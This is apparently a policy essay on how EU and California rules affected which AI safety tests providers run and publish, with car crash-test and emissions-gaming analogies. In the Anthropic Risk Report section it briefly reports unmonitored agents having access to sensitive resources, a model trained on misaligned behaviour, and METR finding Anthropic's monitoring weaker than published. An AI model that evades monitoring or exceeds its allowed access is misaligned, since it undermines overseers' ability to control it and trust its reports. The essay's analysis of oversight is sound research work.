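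According to the Future of Life Institute, the largest effect for Gemini 3.1 Pro was an odds ratio of 3.6 compared with the group without AI, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. If 20% of people without AI changed their belief (odds of 1 to 4), this ratio would mean that about 47% did so after talking to the model. Google DeepMind judged the result to be below its alert threshold. It kept manipulation as a category in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026.

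Anthropic's position on manipulation changed too. When Anthropic introduced its compliance framework in December 2025, it did not list manipulation among the risks. A later page on its voluntary commitments says that the framework also covers harmful manipulation, but Anthropic does not give a reason there. The EU Code is a likely reason, because California's law concerns mass casualties and billion-dollar damage, which manipulation would rarely cause in a single incident.

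Anthropic tested Opus 4.7 on two simulated influence campaigns, each with three levels of resistance from the simulated social media platform. Even without its usual refusals, the model needed substantial human direction for most steps. Anthropic was already studying election-related risks voluntarily, so it might have run these tests even without the Code.

OpenAI, too, brought manipulation back in its May 2026 compliance framework, which lists it as a systemic risk and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. But the framework sets three capability tiers for each of the other named risks and none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may address such risks better than testing before release. The institute found no manipulation tests in the GPT-5.5 system card.

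OpenAI's argument has some merit. The success of an influence campaign depends on fake accounts, audiences and coordination, which a test of the model alone can't measure, and OpenAI regularly reports on campaigns it has disrupted. But monitoring can catch a campaign only after it has begun, and only on the company's own services. It also doesn't give regulators an estimate of how persuasive a new model is before its release. Google DeepMind's study shows that providers can produce such an estimate.

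The Code therefore seems to have had a modest effect. It made it hard for signatories to leave manipulation off their official lists of risks, but by June 2026 it had not led all of them to test for manipulation.

### Tests that became rarer

If the law favors certain tests, providers may neglect others. One candidate is the human uplift study. The Future of Life Institute found none for any of the nine models it examined, although three of the companies had reported such work before:

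- Anthropic ran a controlled trial with Opus 4.6 but not with Opus 4.7.
- OpenAI had not mentioned a randomized trial since its system card for GPT-5.
- Researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro in a randomized laboratory trial, but Google DeepMind reported no new trial for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The EU Code lists uplift studies as only one of several acceptable methods, so a signatory can choose a cheaper one. Companies also have other reasons to avoid uplift studies. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that more frequent releases called for automated tests that could keep up, with occasional slower investigations. A trial in a real laboratory can take longer than the time between two model releases. A company that has already decided to apply its stronger safeguards also learns less from another trial. Anthropic resumed testing with human participants for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, but without a comparison group that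 lacked access to the model.

Regulation might also have changed which tests of social impact providers run. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel et al., 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models and 183 post-release evaluations, and included interviews with developers. It covered subjects such as bias, privacy, environmental impact and labor practices. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time in areas such as bias and environmental impact. Academics, nonprofits and other outsiders evaluated bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously, but only developers could give reliable figures on matters such as training infrastructure and the labor behind content moderation.

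The decline is consistent with displacement but does not prove it. Most of the reports that Reuel and colleagues studied predate the EU duties, so those duties cannot have started the trend. The interviews are better evidence that law matters, because they suggest developers often gave these disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them. A law that covers only some risks could therefore widen the gap.

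The Code favors some risks over others. Signatories must always consider the four named risks, while the European Commission's published text lists discrimination, privacy, the environment and public mental health only as examples to draw on when a provider looks for further risks. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and do not discuss how they choose which risks to test. This criticism applies to companies' choices both before and after the Code, since their earlier frameworks had much the same focus.

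### Mental health and emotional reliance

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI announced that it would expand its standard safety tests for future models. It already tested how models responded to users at risk of suicide or self-harm, and it would also test responses to other mental health emergencies, such as psychosis, and to users becoming emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. These additions had little to do with the four named risks.

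Legal pressure on OpenAI had risen in the previous two months. In August, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. In September, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. The new tests addressed similar dangers, so the lawsuit and the inquiry probably at least hastened them.

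There were also other causes. In April 2025, before the lawsuit, OpenAI wrote that it was studying its models' "relational capabilities", including their effects on emotional well-being. That month it also withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. The episode gave the company a commercial reason to test how its models treated users. The Code's mention of public mental health may have added a little pressure, but the threat of damages was more immediate.

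Along with the tests, OpenAI announced that its updated model behaved as desired in 97% of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. The company had consulted more than 170 mental health experts, and the better responses may well have helped users. But OpenAI defined the desired behavior, trained the model to show it and then graded the result with an automated system. The score therefore shows that the training worked on that kind of conversation. Researchers would have to follow users to learn whether they became less dependent on ChatGPT.

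### Who chooses the tests?

AI companies have mostly decided for themselves which evaluations to run. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that this gives companies too much influence over their own regulation. Companies that create and sell AI also design and promote many of the evaluations, then use them in marketing and as evidence for or against new laws.

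The essay mainly argues that AI companies often use evaluations in place of standards. A technical standard, such as one for medical devices, is an agreed way of doing something. Experts in the subject develop it, and a recognized body usually approves it after hearing from the people affected. Engineers then use evaluations to check whether a product meets the standard. In AI, Abdu and Jacobs say, the evaluation often comes first, before any such agreement exists. When companies describe evaluations in the language of standards, they borrow the authority of a process they have not gone through. A company that designs a test of election misinformation or child safety then seems to be an expert on elections or children.

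Abdu and Jacobs also point to Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei compared AI with aircraft and cars, said that the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and called for funding for measurement. Abdu and Jacobs read the testimony as a case for delaying regulation and leaving technical experts, many of them in industry, at the center of it. That reading is debatable, because Amodei also said the aim was to make a testing regime effective, and Anthropic later endorsed California's law.

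OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is a better example of their concern. The company wrote the criteria for its main list of risks and then decided persuasion did not meet them. One criterion is that a risk must be measurable. A company that applies it strictly can leave a risk off the list because nobody has built a good test, and then has less reason to build one. OpenAI's list for further research is meant to prevent this, but the company did not put persuasion on that list either.

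The usual reply is that only the companies have the expertise and access to test advanced models. Abdu and Jacobs themselves note that many technical experts work in industry rather than government. The AI Office has only a small safety staff. Before release, outsiders can test a model, remove its refusals or see its training only if the provider lets them.

The argument from expertise is weaker than the argument from access. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio and another set of biology questions from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, so even a leading provider relies on outsiders for specialist knowledge. Most experts on elections or mental health also work outside AI companies. Lack of access is a real obstacle for outsiders, but providers can grant access, as OpenAI did to the British testers, and the Commission can now demand it. A provider's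 control of its model is a good reason for it to run many of the tests, but a much weaker reason for it to decide which risks to test for.

Abdu and Jacobs analyze how people talk about evaluations, and do not measure whether tests designed by companies give more favorable results than independent ones. They want standards to be agreed before evaluations are run, with subject experts and the people affected taking part. They acknowledge that powerful companies have captured ordinary standards, so a formal process is not enough on its own. Another difficulty is that consensus can take years, while models can master a test within months.

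Public bodies could decide which risks matter and what the evidence must establish, and leave the tests to specialists who can revise them quickly. The Code did part of this by naming four risks. For manipulation, its evidence requirements were loose enough for OpenAI to propose monitoring instead of a test.

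## Has regulation changed which results providers publish?

A provider that runs a test can still withhold the result. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, explained why silence often gains a company nothing. They assumed that a seller can prove the quality of its product at no cost. Buyers should then take silence as a sign of poor quality, so every seller except the worst does better by publishing.

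### Four providers and one test

Suppose four providers run the same safeguard evaluation and score 20, 40, 60 and 80. A regulator knows these four scores but not which provider got which. Each provider must either publish its true score or stay silent.

Suppose four providers score 80, 60, 40 and 20. If none publishes its score, the regulator can only credit each with the average, 50. The provider with 80 does better by publishing. The other three now average 40, so the one with 60 publishes too. That leaves an average of 30, so the provider with 40 also publishes. The regulator can then work out that the last provider scored 20, whether or not it publishes.

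This reasoning depends on several assumptions, most of which fail for AI evaluations, so it does not show that a law requiring publication would be almost unnecessary.

Publishing has drawbacks, such as legal risk or help to competitors. Boyan Jovanovic analyzed this case in *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982). If the drawbacks are equivalent to a loss of 15 points for each provider, the providers with 80 and 60 points still publish. The provider with 40 would end up with 25, so it stays silent and lets the regulator credit it with 30. If the loss is 25 points, only the best provider publishes.

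The regulator may also not know whether a result exists, a problem that Ronald Dye studied in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose each provider has an even chance of never having run the test. Providers that scored 60 or 80 publish, while those that scored 20 or 40 can stay silent and pass for providers with no result. Two-thirds of silent providers then have no result and would average 50 if tested, while the other third are hiding scores that average 30. The regulator should credit a silent provider with about 43, so a provider that scored 40 gains a little from silence. A provider would also take a risk by revealing that it had run the test.

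Grossman and Milgrom also assumed that everyone agrees which results are good. But a high score on finding software flaws attracts security teams and worries regulators, so a provider that leaves out its score may be hiding either strength or weakness. Outsiders also usually cannot verify a figure in a system card, because they lack the questions, the model's answers or the version tested.

Finally, readers have to notice when a result is missing and be suspicious enough of the omission. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, reports laboratory experiments in which people who could disclose a number often withheld low ones, and the people guessing the withheld numbers guessed too high. Omissions are harder to notice in a system card, because someone reading 200 pages has to remember which tests appeared in the previous card.

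### Legal duties to publish, and legal risks in publishing

A law can fix some of these failures. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, so they cannot plausibly tell the AI Office that they have no results. The public is in a weaker position, because Measure 10.2 of the EU Code of Practice requires signatories to publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as" this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but the provider can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

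The provider first judges what it is necessary to publish. It could send the AI Office every score but publish only a few paragraphs, and an outsider would have trouble showing that it had breached the Code. Independent researchers could then not check whether officials had read the evidence correctly.

California's SB 53 sets a firmer minimum. A large developer must publish its transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. If it redacts trade secrets or material that would endanger security, it must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. The description lets readers see that something is missing and question the omission.

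SB 53 also penalizes false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This discourages invented figures, but it may discourage precise ones too. If a company writes that its safeguards blocked 99% of attacks, a prosecutor can compare the number with internal records. It would be harder to prove that a company lied when it called its safeguards "robust". A cautious lawyer would therefore approve the results that the law requires and question most additional detail.

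Older laws on deceptive business practices create a similar risk. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they challenge OpenAI's assurances that ChatGPT was safe, especially for children. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

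These are claims about the product as a whole, and OpenAI could lose such a case even if every figure in its system cards were correct. But evaluation results could still become evidence. For example, when OpenAI announced in 2025 that it had improved responses to emotionally reliant users, it also revealed that the previous version had behaved as desired in only half of the difficult conversations. Someone harmed by that version could quote the figure in court. A company that publishes an improvement usually has to reveal how poorly the earlier version performed, so its lawyers may prefer to publish neither number.

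Securities law, by contrast, encourages disclosure, because a company that sells shares can be liable for leaving out facts that matter to investors. That may help explain why Anthropic gave investors a more alarming account of its AI progress than it gave in its system card.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 began with a result that OpenAI itself had announced. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that Sam Altman called the company's first to reach "high" for cybersecurity on the Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks but was taking precautions, including automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced capabilities.

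Within a week, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, which requires a company to follow its own published framework. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) once a model reached "high" for cybersecurity, and the Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them (Fortune, 2026).

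OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It said that it required the extra safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the latter. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and it had explained its intended meaning in the model's safety report.

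The dispute therefore depends on how to read one passage of the framework and how well OpenAI could measure autonomy. The second question is harder for outsiders to answer, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not definitively show that the model lacked the ability. A company also invites suspicion when it clarifies a rule in the same week that the rule first becomes inconvenient, even if it always intended that reading.

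No enforcement action over the release was public by early December 2026. California's Attorney General may have examined the complaint and found it weak, or may never have pursued it. Without a ruling, other companies do not know how strictly California will interpret their frameworks, but they have seen that a published rating can be the basis of a complaint. A company can reduce that risk by writing clearer rules or promising less. OpenAI published its separate compliance framework three months later, though it has not linked the framework to the complaint.

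### What the transparency scores measure

The longest-running measurement of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have produced since 2023. It scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reveals what it pays the workers who label its data. The average score rose sharply and then fell back, but the method changed each time.

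| Edition | Companies | Average score | How the researchers obtained the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | They searched public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Companies submitted reports on the same indicators |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | Seven companies submitted reports on revised indicators, and the researchers prepared the other six |

Much of the first rise happened because academics asked companies for information. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that companies revealed new information on about 17 of the 100 indicators, on average, while preparing their submissions. The academics had no legal power, but their request led companies to publish more, at least on questions that would affect a public score.

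The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says that the researchers added indicators and made several existing ones stricter. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives the lowest score as 14, for xAI and Midjourney. Even if all four newcomers had scored 14, the other nine companies would have averaged about 52, still below the previous year's 58. Adding the newcomers therefore cannot explain the whole fall, but the stricter indicators might explain the rest.

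Some companies' scores seem to have fallen too far for that to be the only explanation. Stanford HAI reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, and Mistral's fell as well. IBM scored 95 under the same stricter rules, so a high score was possible. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, finished in the middle. The researchers suspect that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

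Who prepared the report may also have affected the results. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Meta among the companies that submitted their own reports, while the researchers wrote the reports for Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. A company that does not prepare its own report cannot use it to disclose new information.

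The Index provides little evidence about the effect of regulation. All 13 models in the 2025 edition, including OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Llama 4, came out before the EU duties began in August 2025. Many of the indicators also cover training data, computing and how people use a model, and companies could disclose less about these while publishing more safety tests. The scores do show that competition for a good reputation was not steadily making companies more open before the laws arrived.

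### What the public could not see at Anthropic

Anthropic's Risk Reports show how much a company can reveal and withhold in the same document. Anthropic publishes them under its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy to argue that its models' risks are acceptable. In the August 2026 edition, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that it had processed 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* covers further admissions, including that the company had trained a model on misaligned behavior during a production run and that unmonitored agents had once had access to sensitive resources.

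Anthropic published these results even though they were unflattering. But it also kept private a fuller version of the report, which METR read.

METR published its first review on October 20. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had less faith in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could have reached the same overall rating but would probably have trusted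 the monitoring too much.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or cut any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A right of veto is a problem even if a company never uses it, because the public cannot tell whether it has blocked any reviews.

METR had far more access for its next project, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks interviewing staff and studying internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the team could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether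 its findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers could at least see how much they were taking on trust.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

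The public sentence may well have been true, but a factor of two was also Anthropic's threshold for early warning, so "not yet" suggested a margin that the estimate hardly provided. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The private evidence mainly changed METR's view of whether a warning was due.

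Earlier reviews involved less secrecy. When METR (2026) reviewed a report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, it saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions beyond what the text notes. The November project covered more sensitive material, and a company that lets reviewers see more will usually have more to redact, so these cases do not show that Anthropic became more secretive during the year.

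Review can also lead to fuller publication. In May 2026, METR (2026) issued an updated review of the February Risk Report because it expected Anthropic to revise the public text. But this depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that groups like METR get access at companies' discretion. It also notes that one of the November report's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR takes no payment from AI companies, and it has since changed its rules so that a reviewer in that position would have to withdraw.

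### When withholding is reasonable

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive. McCandlish also argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would add to the danger METR was worried about.

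The argument has some force, but a company would have a commercial reason to hide the details even if they were harmless, and outsiders cannot tell which reason led to a particular redaction. OpenAI's experience suggests that a company can share more. Two weeks after METR's report, OpenAI published a study of its own research that, according to Mother Jones, contained richer data. The study found only a small increase in the rate of progress. The comparison is slightly unfair to Anthropic, because a company with a small speed-up has fewer valuable methods to protect. It also has a more reassuring result, which disclosure theory predicts it would be more willing to publish.

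Providers also have reasons for secrecy that have less to do with profit. A full record of testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons could contain instructions for making them. A precise account of a safeguard's weaknesses would help attackers until the company fixed those weaknesses. Test questions also lose much of their value once they are public.

None of these reasons justifies withholding a whole evaluation. A provider that keeps its virology questions secret can still publish how many there were, who wrote them, how human experts scored on them and whether the model's refusals were switched off. It can report that attackers got past a safeguard in 3% of attempts without explaining how. Even a score can occasionally be sensitive, for example if it reveals that a model already in use is unusually good at some kind of attack, but delaying publication briefly would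 usually be enough.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Cotra says that claims about losing control of AI are still too vague for an auditor to verify, so outside scientists need to see the evidence and interpret it themselves. Companies would learn from it too. Social and legal obstacles make it hard for competitors to share details privately, so they mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents. The public could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to choose a friendly one.

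Cotra accepts that publication has limits. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Publication also cannot replace a regulator's access, since some evidence will always be too dangerous to publish. But if only the regulator sees the evidence, it may misread a technical result and nobody outside could notice.

### More system cards, with uneven contents

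Before the laws took effect, even leading companies sometimes released a model without its safety results. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, telling TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model. xAI published its model card for Grok 4 about six weeks after releasing the model. California's law now makes such delays illegal for models above its computing threshold, and companies no longer decide for themselves which of those models count as frontier models.

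SB 53 has done less to standardize what the documents contain. On February 5, 2026, five weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with a 212-page system card. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex the same day with much shorter documentation that covered far fewer benchmarks. Anthropic also published long cards before the law, and most of its 2026 models were below California's computing threshold, so legal requirements can explain only part of what it publishes.

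The largest American companies now have to publish a framework and release each new frontier model with a report, so publication has become more uniform in that respect. Anthropic also publishes more than it used to, though by choice, in Risk Reports that cover internal models and embarrassing failures an ordinary system card would omit. There is no good evidence that regulation has made providers hide results they used to publish. The clearest decline in disclosure, recorded in the Transparency Index, came before most of the new duties and mainly concerned information other than evaluation results. But the legal risks are recent, and companies may well become more guarded once a court or regulator penalizes one of them for something it published.

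## What happened when car tests became ratings and legal limits?

Carmakers have worked under published tests for decades, and two of those tests had different effects. American insurers crash-test cars and publish ratings, and people in better-rated cars are less likely to die on the road. The EU set legal limits on fuel use as measured in a laboratory, and carmakers then achieved much of the improvement only in the laboratory.

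### The side of the car that the insurers tested

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by American car insurers, introduced its small overlap test in 2012. The driver's-side 25% of a car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour, to imitate hitting a tree, a utility pole or the corner of another vehicle. The impact bypasses the main front structure, which absorbs the energy in most frontal crashes, so a car that does well in other tests can do badly in this one. IIHS rates the result good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Only two of the 11 cars in the first round earned a good rating.

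Carmakers responded quickly. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles since the test began, and that nearly three-quarters of them then earned a good rating. But IIHS had tested only the driver's side, because every car on the road has a driver and many have no passenger.

To see whether passengers had benefited too, IIHS engineers ran the same crash on the right side of seven small SUVs, all with good driver-side ratings. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The crash pushed the RAV4's structure up to 13 inches further into the cabin than the driver-side test had, and a door opened. The difference was 10 inches on the Nissan Rogue, and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off.

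With the cars' bumper covers off, only the RAV4 and the Rogue looked different on the two sides. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical but also gave way more on the passenger side. IIHS thinks their makers probably used a stronger material or a few extra millimeters of thickness on the driver's side alone.

Drivers were better protected, and IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly, so it would be harsh to call this cheating. Toyota, whose RAV4 had gone from a poor rating in 2013 to a good one in 2015, said it had acted at once on the driver's side instead of waiting to re-engineer both sides, according to a statement quoted in News Sniffer's *Risks Higher for Front-Seat Passengers in Some S.U.V. Crashes, Tests Show*. Still, buyers would have been wrong to assume that a "good" rating covered the front passenger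 too.

IIHS also repeated an older test on the passenger side of the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V. In that test, 40% of the car's front hits the barrier. Both cars did about as well as they had on the driver's side. Other countries also run this test, including some where the driver sits on the right, so a carmaker that sells the same model worldwide has to strengthen both sides. No other organization ran the small overlap test, so nobody was checking how the right side did in that kind of crash.

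IIHS began rating passenger-side protection in 2017 and required a good or acceptable result for its top 2018 award. Ten midsize cars in the first group earned a good rating, according to The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017). None in the group had a marginal or poor structure, and airbags and belts most urgently needed improvement, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). The group did not include the SUVs from the earlier study, so the better results do not show that manufacturers had fixed those models within a year. Toyota said it had been strengthening both sides on its new platforms since the 2016 Prius, and the redesigned 2019 RAV4 earned a good passenger-side rating.

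The same thing happened with the back seat. By 2022 nearly every new car did well in the 40% test, which had no dummy in the back. IIHS found that in newer cars a belted person in the back was 46% more likely to be fatally injured than one in the front, mainly because the front had become much safer. IIHS then added a rear dummy, and only two of the first 15 small SUVs it tested earned a good rating.

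### Do better ratings mean fewer deaths?

A rating that leaves out some passengers can still save many lives. In *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes* (2011), Eric Teoh and Adrian Lund of IIHS examined ten years of American crashes. When another vehicle struck the driver's side, drivers of vehicles with a good side rating were 70% less likely to die than drivers of vehicles with a poor one. The reduction was 64% for an acceptable rating and 49% for a marginal one. Teoh and Lund adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight, and they included only vehicles with standard side airbags, so the difference was not due to some vehicles lacking them.

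Swedish researchers Anders Kullgren, Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall found a similar pattern for Euro NCAP, the European program that awards cars up to five stars. In *Comparison Between Euro NCAP Test Results and Real-World Crash Data* (2010), they compared the ratings with injuries in two-car crashes. The difference between five-star and two-star cars was largest for fatal injuries, with the risk about 68% lower in five-star cars (margin of error: 32 percentage points). The risk of a serious or fatal injury was 23% lower, and the risk of any injury was 10% lower.

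IIHS found a much smaller benefit for the small overlap test. Drivers of vehicles rated good were about 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor. A smaller benefit is plausible because the figure averages over all frontal crashes, and only some of them resemble the test.

These studies compare cars that people chose to buy, so careful drivers may be more common in the safer ones. Manufacturers also tend to improve several things in a redesign, so changes that the test did not prompt may explain some of the improvement in safety. And most of these researchers worked for insurers or road authorities that support the ratings. But the death counts come from public crash records, which neither carmakers nor testers control, and the results agree across two continents and several tests. Designing a car to pass a good crash test does seem to make it safer in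 similar crashes.

### Europe's laboratory fuel test

The EU measured fuel use with a procedure called the New European Driving Cycle. A professional driver took the car through a fixed series of speeds and accelerations on a treadmill for cars while instruments captured the exhaust. A car's carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions depend directly on how much fuel it burns, so this test gave both figures. A separate test measured how easily the car rolled.

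The rules gave carmakers a lot of freedom. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, explain that carmakers paid the laboratories that ran the tests, and that nothing expressly prevented them from submitting a modified car. They removed optional equipment, side mirrors and roof racks, taped over the seams in the bodywork, over-inflated the tires and kept the air conditioning off. Because the test speeds never changed, they could also tune an engine to those exact speeds. These measures lowered the official figure without saving the eventual owner any fuel.

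Until 2007, no European policy depended directly on that figure, though it appeared on labels and in advertisements. That year the EU announced a limit on the average emissions of each carmaker's new cars. The limit, 130 grams of CO2 per kilometer adjusted for the weight of the cars, became law in 2009 and fully binding in 2015. Reynaert (2020), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, calculates that a carmaker at 146 grams, the average in 2007, would have owed €1,280 for every car it sold, when the average car cost €22,250. Several countries also began to base car taxes on the official figures.

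### How much of the improvement was real

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, has compared official figures with drivers' actual fuel use for years. It expresses the gap as a percentage of the official figure, so a car rated at 100 grams that emits 139 on the road has a gap of 39%. That was the average for new cars in 2017, more than four times the 2001 average, according to ICCT's *From laboratory to road*, which draws on about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. Official emissions fell 30% over the same period, from 170 to 119 grams. The growing gap canceled about two-thirds of that improvement, according to the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *New analysis shows real-world fuel economy 'gap' stabilising*.

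The Global Fuel Economy Initiative quotes a 2001 gap of 8% from an earlier ICCT report. By that estimate, real emissions were about 184 grams in 2001 and 165 in 2017. They fell by roughly 18 grams while the official figure fell by 51.

Wind, rain, hills, traffic and driving style all affect fuel use, so a gap alone does not prove gaming. *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, a review of these influences, attributes only part of the gap to leeway in the official procedure. The growth of the gap is much stronger evidence of gaming, because European weather and hills did not change after 2007.

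Reynaert and Sallee measured that growth with records from a Dutch fuel-card company, covering 24 million fill-ups by about 266,000 drivers. The gap rose from around 12% for cars released in 1998, when the data began, to almost 55% for those released in 2014. The level may be unusual, since most of these people drove company cars and did not pay for their own fuel. But the sharp rise remained after Reynaert and Sallee accounted for the model, the distance driven, the time of year and the location of the filling station. If people drove more carelessly because fuel cost them less, the gap should have been larger for diesels, which are more efficient, but it was not.

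The gap rose at every carmaker studied, and by 2014 about 65% of the apparent gain in fuel economy since the policy began was false. This is close to the ICCT's estimate of two-thirds, although the two estimates cover different periods and use partly different data.

Reynaert instead estimated how much of the faster fall in emissions after 2007 was real. After removing the effect of changes in cars' size, weight and power, Reynaert found that official emissions fell about 2.4 percentage points a year faster after the announcement than before it, while on-road emissions fell only about 0.7 points faster. Reynaert concludes that gaming explains about 70% of the additional reduction and better technology about 30%. The data end in 2011. National taxes were also changing during this period, so the EU limit was probably not the only cause.

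In a simulation of the EU limit alone, Reynaert found that it cut real emissions by 5%, compared with a target of 18%. Besides the test, another weakness was that heavier cars had a looser limit, so a company gained less by selling more small ones. Under a single limit for all weights, the simulated cut was 11%. Germany, whose carmakers build heavier cars, had lobbied for adjusting the limit for weight, while France and Italy opposed it.

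### Who gained from the gaming

Reynaert and Sallee find that car buyers probably gained overall, even though they paid for more fuel than the label indicated. Real compliance would have been expensive, and carmakers that avoided it could charge less.

One simulation of the 2007 Dutch car market imposed a rule that required a 5% cut in emissions. Carmakers could comply honestly, by changing prices so that people bought more efficient cars, or fake the whole cut. Even if buyers believed every false figure, faking left them about €215 per household better off than honest compliance did. They lost €17 by choosing the wrong cars but gained €232 from the lower cost of compliance. When there was no rule to avoid, the same gaming cost them €24.

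The result depends on honest compliance being expensive. In the version of the calculation where better technology costs less than the fuel it saves, buyers lost about €375 from gaming. The calculation also leaves out climate effects, which were the reason for the policy. At a price of $40 per ton of carbon, Reynaert and Sallee value the difference between the apparent and actual emissions cuts at $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014.

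Competition gave even carmakers that would have preferred to test fairly a strong reason to game the tests. In the simulation, a carmaker that tested honestly while all its competitors gamed the tests lost 16% of its profit under the rule, compared with 10% without it. A carmaker that gamed the tests while all its competitors were honest gained 38% under the rule, compared with 20% without it.

### Volkswagen

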